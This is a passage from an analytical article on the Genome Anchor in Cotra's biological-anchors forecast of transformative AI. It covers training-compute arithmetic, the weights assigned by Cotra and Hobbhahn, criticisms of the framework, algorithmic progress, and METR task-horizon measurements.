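| Genome Anchor (hypothetical) | 7.5e8 | 1e14 to 1e15 | 1e5 to 1e6 | |
| Shuvaev and colleagues, digits | 1,973 | 636,010 | 322 | Size of the code |
| Shuvaev and colleagues, BeamRider | About 900 | 3.3 million | 3,570 | Size of the code |
| Hamidi and colleagues | About 3,000 | About 240,000 | 80 | Size of the code |
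| Kirsch and Schmidhuber | 2,400 | 257,200 | 107 | Both size and lifetime learning |
| Jolicoeur-Martineau, ARC puzzles | 7 million, plus labels | Up to 900,000 | 0.1 | Computation per parameter |

### What makes long lifetimes hard to train

To calculate an exact gradient, a computer runs the model forward, then works backwards through every step. The backward pass needs the model's state at each step, so the computer has to store those states or recalculate them. With 1e14 synapses at one byte each, a single state takes up 100 terabytes. Storing the states for all 1.6 billion steps of a five-year lifetime would take 1.6e23 bytes.

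Developers can save memory by storing a few states and recalculating the ones in between. If they repeatedly halve the stretch they are working on, they need to store only about 31 states at a time, or 3 petabytes for each lifetime. But they then have to recalculate the lifetime roughly 15 times, which would raise the training estimate by about an order of magnitude. DiscoRL uses a form of this technique.

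Experiments with exact gradients are still far from lifetimes of that length. DiscoRL also relies on a method of ordering the calculations that *Scalable Meta-Learning via Mixed-Mode Differentiation* (2025) introduced. The method saved memory and time in every set-up the researchers tried, but those set-ups had only two, four or eight learning updates in the inner loop, on models with 57 million to 306 million parameters. Jolicoeur-Martineau ran out of memory when gradients had to pass through 13 consecutive uses of the tiny network.

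The usual workaround is to follow the gradient through only the last part of the calculation, but this can lose a lot of information. When Jolicoeur-Martineau did this within each cycle of the Tiny Recursive Model, its Sudoku score fell from 87.4% to 56.5%. Cutting the gradient between cycles did much less harm, because the model received feedback on its answer after every round. Such frequent feedback is possible for a puzzle with a known solution, but much harder to provide for abilities that take years to appear.

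Kirsch and Schmidhuber avoided the problem with evolution strategies, a method that only compares the final scores of slightly different codes. The method doesn't need a record of the lifetime, and they found it allowed longer lifetimes and steadier training than exact gradients. However, they note that it works best with few parameters. The scores become a noisier guide as the number of parameters grows, and the Genome Anchor has about 300,000 times as many as their system.

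Even without gradients, the size of the state is a problem. Copies of an ordinary network share the same weights, so a chip can fetch each weight from memory once and apply it to many inputs. But each copy of the genome-sized model would have its own 1e14 changing numbers. If it read all of them ten times per subjective second, it would do only ten operations for every byte it read. Current AI chips can do a few hundred operations in the time they take to read a byte, so they would be idle more than 95% of the time. A design that used each synapse only about once a second, as the brain does, would waste much less.

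More chips let developers run more lifetimes at once, but the steps within one lifetime still have to happen in order. At 1,000 times human speed, a five-year lifetime takes almost two days. Kirsch and Schmidhuber used 10,000 rounds of adjustment for their 2,400 parameters. If the genome-sized model needed no more rounds than that and had to finish a lifetime before each one, training would take 50 years. With a horizon of five months, it would take about four years.

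Each copy would have to run 50,000 times faster than a person to finish the five-year version in one year. That would take 5e20 FLOP per second per copy, or half a million chips at 1e15 FLOP per second each. The chips would have to exchange their results within each step, which would last two millionths of a second, enough time for light to travel 600 metres.

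## Why forecasters gave the hypothesis low weight

Cotra gave the Genome Anchor a weight of 10%, which is her probability that the least computation needed for a transformative model, with the methods of 2020, lies roughly where the anchor predicts. The model need not have a genome-like design, because Cotra counts any training run in an anchor's predicted range as a success for that anchor. An ordinary network that became transformative after 3e33 FLOP could therefore count in favour of the Genome Anchor.

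### Cotra's reasons for 10%

She doubted that researchers could design a genome-like architecture within a few years. If networks could do so much computation with so few parameters, and still learn from only a few data points per parameter, they would have needed much less compute to train for language, games and images, so researchers would probably have adopted such designs already.

This argument assumes that researchers had looked hard enough to find such designs if they existed, but later experiments have not contradicted its conclusion. Shuvaev and colleagues showed that a code hundreds of times smaller than a network could specify it, but finding the code took more data than ordinary training did.

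Cotra was more sympathetic to the reading in which genome size only indicates how many of an ordinary network's training examples have to be long. But she thought that if either reading were correct, meta-learning should already have produced more impressive results. Her evidence is a calculation for the mouse genome, which also converts to 7.5e8 parameters. She supposed that a model running at 1e11 FLOP per subjective second could learn to pick up new video games, and that its training would need one hour-long example per parameter:

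1e11 × 3,600 × 7.5e8 = 2.7e23 FLOP

At 1e17 FLOP per dollar, that much compute would cost $2.7 million, though Cotra's text gives $2.25 million. She estimated that an ordinary network for the same task would have cost about $200 million. AlphaStar had cost about $1 million, so several companies could have afforded the cheaper version. Yet no model could learn a complicated new game in a few subjective minutes, which Cotra called substantial evidence against the hypothesis.

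The evidence is weaker than she suggests. The calculation uses one example per parameter, but her own scaling law requires 29, which would raise the cost to about $77 million. The mouse-sized genome would then cut the cost only about threefold compared with the ordinary network, so it is much less surprising that nobody had paid for the experiment by 2020.

She concludes that the genome is a somewhat plausible guide to the share of long examples, but not clearly better than others. She gives no calculation leading from these considerations to 10%, and says the weights depend on intuitions that vary between people.

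### Why the Neural Network anchors got most of the weight

The three Neural Network anchors share 65% of the weight. Cotra had thought about them most, and they assume models much like the ones that already worked. Simple versions of SGD had trained networks to do many useful things, including modelling language, which she considered an important part of many transformative tasks. She also thought short-horizon models could automate a good deal of paid work, probably more than 5%, or make it much more efficient. Programmers were already using language models to complete their code.

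Existing models could not learn new skills quickly, but Cotra thought this might be only because they were too small. The framework implied that the models of 2020 should be clearly less capable than mice and only somewhat more capable than bees, and their actual abilities did not seem to contradict this.

Cotra treated the long-horizon network as a default that probably overstated the compute required. She gave an 80% chance that it or something requiring less compute would work, though she could see how someone might say one in three. She gave the medium horizon the largest single weight, 30%, because engineers seemed likely to find ways to shorten the horizon. If meta-learning naively required feedback over several months, shortcuts would have to cut that time by two or three orders of magnitude to reach the medium range, but by five or six to reach the short range.

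Two of the weights are remainders. The Lifetime, short-horizon, Genome and medium-horizon anchors add up to 65%, which leaves 15% of the 80% for the long horizon. Cotra gave a 90% chance that the computation used by evolution or less would be enough, so the Evolution Anchor gets the 10% between 80% and 90%. If she had trusted the genome more and changed nothing else, the extra weight would have come from the long-horizon network.

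Cotra lowered the probability of amounts of computation that companies could already buy, and gave anchors less weight if they lost probability as a result. This explains almost none of the Genome Anchor's low weight. It mainly affected the Lifetime Anchor and, to a lesser extent, the short-horizon network, which lost about 10%.

### Hobbhahn's 1%

Marius Hobbhahn, later of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, gave the most explicit verdict on the Genome Anchor. In *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines*, Hobbhahn (2022) made three new versions of the forecast: a best guess, an aggressive one, and one that reflected his overall impression. He gave the Genome Anchor a weight of 1% in all three, explaining that he found the translation from bytes of DNA to parameters implausible.

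An error in converting bytes to parameters would not justify such a low weight, because plausible corrections change the training estimate by one or two orders of magnitude, which is modest compared with the spread of Cotra's forecast. Hobbhahn's objection is stronger if he means, as Byrnes argued, that DNA isn't the counterpart of trained parameters at all.

Hobbhahn's best guess gave 2036 as the median date for training compute to become affordable, compared with about 2052 in the version of Cotra's forecast he started from. His new weights were only part of the reason. He also thought a transformative model could run on about a third of the brain's computation, where Cotra assumed ten times the brain's, and he expected faster algorithmic progress. He thought she went too far in lowering the probability that affordable amounts of compute would be enough, since something like GPT-5 might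 conceivably be transformative. GPT-5 came out in 2025 and did not transform the economy in Cotra's sense, which favours her on that point. Hobbhahn's dates had already moved further from hers by December 2023, when he considered even his aggressive version too slow and his own median was 2030 or earlier.

### Objections to the framework as a whole

Other well-known criticisms concern the framework as a whole. The economist David Roodman reviewed a draft in April 2020 and objected to how Cotra combined the anchors. She averaged their distributions, so the result includes every value that is possible under any anchor. Roodman pointed out that the anchors are all supposed to measure the same quantity. Bayesian statisticians combine uncertain measurements of one quantity by multiplying their distributions and rescaling the result.

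Averaging two anchors can give a very different result from multiplying them. Suppose one anchor's distribution is centered on 1e31 FLOP and another's on 1e38, and both are bell-shaped with equal width on a logarithmic scale. Averaging them gives a distribution with two peaks. Multiplying them gives a single, narrower peak at about 3e34, a value that is unlikely under either anchor. Roodman wanted forecasters to ask how the anchors could be reconciled rather than multiply them mechanically. He preferred one model that combined an inner loop with an outer one, in which researchers' design work corresponds to evolution.

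Multiplying the distributions is a poor fit for Cotra's anchors because they are rival hypotheses. A transformative model can't need feedback after a few seconds and also need to wait a year for it, so a compromise between those two anchors would describe neither. Multiplying would also give narrow distributions the most influence. The Genome Anchor's distribution is narrow largely because the number of bytes in the genome is well known, but knowing that number precisely is not evidence that it determines training compute.

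In an April 2022 review, Jennifer Lin questioned whether the architectures of that time could scale to general intelligence. She also argued that nobody knows how to specify a set of architectures that includes a suitable one but is small enough to search efficiently. As Ahuja and Schmidt summarise her argument, rerunning evolution would require a complex environment, a range of designs like the one evolution explored, and simulated bodies to connect those designs to the environment. Without a suitable range of designs, even the Evolution Anchor's amount of computation might not be enough.

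Lin made this point about evolution, but it also applies to the Genome Anchor, which relies on engineers to supply a suitable architecture. How seriously to take the problem depends mostly on prior beliefs. One reader of Lin's review said Lin gave about 50% to a possibility that Cotra put at 10%, and the reader thought even 5% was generous.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned about the dangers of advanced AI, rejected the whole method in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works*. According to Scott Alexander's *Biological Anchors* (2022), Yudkowsky did not trust the anchors and expected a paradigm shift that a steady rate of algorithmic progress could not represent. He also thought transformative AI would come sooner than Cotra predicted. He argued that if deep learning would take until the 2050s, researchers would probably find something better before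 then, and if it worked sooner, her date would be wrong anyway.

Yudkowsky would not have given the Genome Anchor a weight of 1% or 10%, because he would not have used any of the anchors. His conclusion about dates has held up better than Cotra's, but it is less clear that his reason for it has. According to Astral Codex Ten, deep learning simply succeeded early and no new paradigm has appeared. Others count reasoning models, which use extra computation while answering, as the kind of change Yudkowsky had in mind.

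Karnofsky, in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, agreed with most of the specific criticisms he had heard, but still valued the method for setting limits on when transformative AI might arrive. The genome anchor does little to set those limits because its estimate is in the middle of the range. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* doubted that a distribution covering more than 20 orders of magnitude should reduce anyone's uncertainty by much.

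In 2022, Cotra moved her median forecast for transformative AI from about 2050 to about 2040 and raised her probability of it arriving by 2036 from 15% to 35%. A commenter on her update questioned whether the brain's rate of computation is a good guide to a model's, which the Genome Anchor and the Neural Network anchors both assume. An animal can get twice as much data only by living twice as long or processing more every second, and both are hard. To compensate, animals may have evolved brains larger than a model trained on plenty of data would need to be.

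If the commenter is right, the Genome Anchor needs a smaller correction than the other anchors. Cutting the model's speed tenfold lowers the genome estimate tenfold, because the number of parameters stays the same. In the Neural Network anchors, the number of parameters also falls, which reduces the data needed, so training compute falls by a factor of about 60.

### Removing the Genome Anchor

The disagreement between 1% and 10% makes almost no difference to the forecast. The overall median falls roughly where the running total of the weights passes 50%, with the anchors ordered by their medians.

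| Anchor, from least to most compute | Cotra's weight | Running total | Running total without the Genome Anchor | Hobbhahn's best guess | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 5% | 5% | 6% | 10% | 10% |
| Neural Network, short horizon | 20% | 25% | 28% | 24% | 34% |
| Genome | 10% | 35% | | 1% | 35% |
| Neural Network, medium horizon | 30% | 65% | 61% | 35% | 70% |
| Neural Network, long horizon | 15% | 80% | 78% | 17% | 87% |
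| Evolution | 10% | 90% | 89% | 3% | 90% |
| More than any anchor predicts | 10% | 100% | 100% | 10% | 100% |

The running total passes 50% at the medium-horizon network in all three cases. In the column without the Genome Anchor, its 10% is divided among the other rows in proportion to their weights. The total would pass 50% at the Genome Anchor only if Cotra had given it more than 30%.

This method ignores the considerable overlap between the distributions. A rough correction is to treat each anchor as a bell curve on a logarithmic scale with a standard deviation of three orders of magnitude. Cotra's weights then give an overall median of about 1.1e35 FLOP, and removing the Genome Anchor raises it to about 2.2e35. The median still roughly doubles if the standard deviation is two or four orders of magnitude. At the growth rate implied by Cotra's forecast, a doubling delays the forecast date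 by about six months.

In the same calculation, Hobbhahn's weights lower the median about fivefold, mainly because he moves weight from the Evolution Anchor to anchors with lower compute estimates. His cut to the Genome Anchor's weight partly offsets this drop.

### Algorithmic progress and the missed date

In his retrospective, Scott Alexander reaches a similar conclusion about the anchors in general, because the highest and lowest estimates roughly cancel out. He attributes most of the forecast's error to algorithmic progress. A critic of the retrospective replied that if a method produces extreme estimates that nobody should believe, its middle estimate deserves suspicion too, even when the extremes balance.

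The error in estimating algorithmic progress began with limited evidence. Cotra had spent less time on this part of the forecast than on any other, and relied mainly on a 2020 paper by Hernandez and Brown. They retrained leading image-recognition models released between 2012 and 2019 and measured how much computation each needed to match AlexNet, the best model of 2012. The 2019 model needed about 44 times less computation than AlexNet, so the amount required had halved every 16 months.

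Cotra thought progress on a transformative task would be slower because researchers could not yet measure it and optimise for it directly, so she assumed the compute needed would halve every two to three and a half years. Efficiency then improved threefold a year, which means the compute needed halved about every seven and a half months. According to Astral Codex Ten, later research found that the apparent speed of progress can differ by a factor of ten between tasks. Matching AlexNet had become an easy task with few improvements left to find, while frontier models still had a lot of room to improve.

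Cotra's caution accounts for only part of the gap. The published figure, a halving every 16 months, is a gain of about 68% a year, so using it unchanged would still have left her well below the threefold rate.

Small differences in growth rate matter so much because they compound. If effective compute (computation adjusted for better algorithms) grew 3.6-fold a year from GPT-3's 1e23 FLOP in 2020, it would reach the Genome Anchor's 3e33 in about 2039 and the medium-horizon network's 3e34 in about 2041. At 10.7-fold a year, the dates would be 2030 and 2031. The choice of growth rate therefore moves the date by nine or ten years, compared with a year or two for the choice between these anchors. Cotra's dates are later than 2041 partly because she did not expect spending to keep growing so fast.

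More detailed models support the same conclusion. In 2023, Tom Davidson extended Cotra's model to allow for AI speeding up AI research, which moved its median from 2053 to 2043. When John Crox replaced Davidson's inputs in 2025 with Epoch AI's measurements and projections, the median moved to 2030.

Newer forecasts have mostly stopped using biology to estimate how much compute is needed. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), from the AI Futures team, forecasts an AI so good at programming that the leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using it. The team's original model estimates the effective compute this requires by extrapolating from the length of the coding tasks that AI systems can complete. Forecasters who use this method don't have to give the Genome Anchor any weight.

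### How close training runs are to 1e33 FLOP

Epoch AI estimates that xAI used about 5e26 FLOP to train Grok 4, which it released in 2025. The raw figure is not directly comparable with Cotra's anchors, because they assume the methods of 2020. If algorithms have become three times as efficient each year since then, the equivalent amount of computation in 2020 methods is:

5e26 × 3^5 = 1.2e29 FLOP

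That is 12 times the Lifetime Anchor's median of 1e28, but about 80 times less than the short-horizon network's median and about 8,000 times less than 1e33. It is 25,000 times less than Cotra's reported genome median of 3e33, and 250,000 times less than the 3e34 obtained by multiplying her central assumptions.

If effective compute continued to grow 10.7-fold a year, the largest training runs would reach 1e33 in 2029, about four years after Grok 4, and 3e34 about a year later. Developers may already have trained newer models with more computation than xAI used for Grok 4, which would narrow the gap.

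The conversion to 2020 methods is the weakest part of this calculation. If methods became twice as efficient each year, Grok 4's training compute would be equivalent to only 1.6e28 FLOP, and if they became four times as efficient, to 5e29. The gains also come from making language models better at the things developers measure. Nobody has spent those years making an outer loop with very long lifetimes more efficient, so the Genome Anchor's training procedure may have improved much less. If it hasn't improved at all, the gap to 1e33 is still 2 million-fold, and closing it with more computing power alone would take about 11 years at 3.6-fold growth a year.

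Reaching 1e33 would not test the idea behind the anchor very well either. If an ordinary language model became transformative at that point, the estimate would have been about right, and by Cotra's definition this could count as a success for the Genome Anchor. But it would be at least as natural to count it as a success for the short-horizon network, because the model would have hundreds of times more parameters than the genome has bytes, and most of its feedback would come from the next word or a short task.

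### Long tasks without generation-long feedback

Current models can already do fairly long tasks without anything like the years-long feedback that the Genome Anchor assumes. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes half the time. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, updated in May 2026, puts this figure at at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

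METR's tasks can't reliably measure beyond sixteen hours, so the true figure could be much higher. METR also tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 but described the results as not robust.

The figure also depends on the kind of task. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* suggests that, on software engineering tasks whose results are easy to check, the task length that models complete half the time is about 20 times what it is on METR's tasks. For work whose results are hard to check, that length could well be shorter than METR's figure.

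The Genome Anchor's central horizon of five years is about 44,000 hours, or 2,700 times as long as METR's figure. But METR's figure measures what a finished model can do, while Cotra's concerns the feedback a model needs during training. A model can learn from short examples and then do longer tasks, as OpenAI's Dota system did.

Alexander's retrospective seems to treat the two measures as one. He concludes that the short-horizon anchor is ruled out because models can now do tasks that take a person much longer than seconds, yet are still not transformative. But the anchor predicts that a brain-sized model trained mostly on short examples would be transformative after about 1e31 FLOP, not once it could do short tasks. Grok 4's equivalent of 1.2e29 FLOP is well below that.

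METR's result shows that a model can learn to do two days of skilled software work, at least half the time, without generation-long feedback in training. This supports the people who told Cotra that skills learned over short periods would carry over to longer ones. It also weakens the case for the Genome Anchor, which depends on long feedback much more than the short- and medium-horizon anchors do.

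METR's tasks do not test whether a model can learn new skills as efficiently as a person, the ability that led Cotra to consider such long horizons. A model can finish a two-day programming task using mostly what it learned in training. But transformative AI may not need to learn that efficiently. Alexander points out that most human projects that take years can be divided into shorter pieces, and that a succession of people who each stay at an AI company for less than a year can still do valuable work. The AI Futures team guessed that models would need to handle tasks of a few weeks to a few months before they could seriously speed up their own development. That is far longer than 16 hours but well below the five years at the centre of the Genome Anchor's range.
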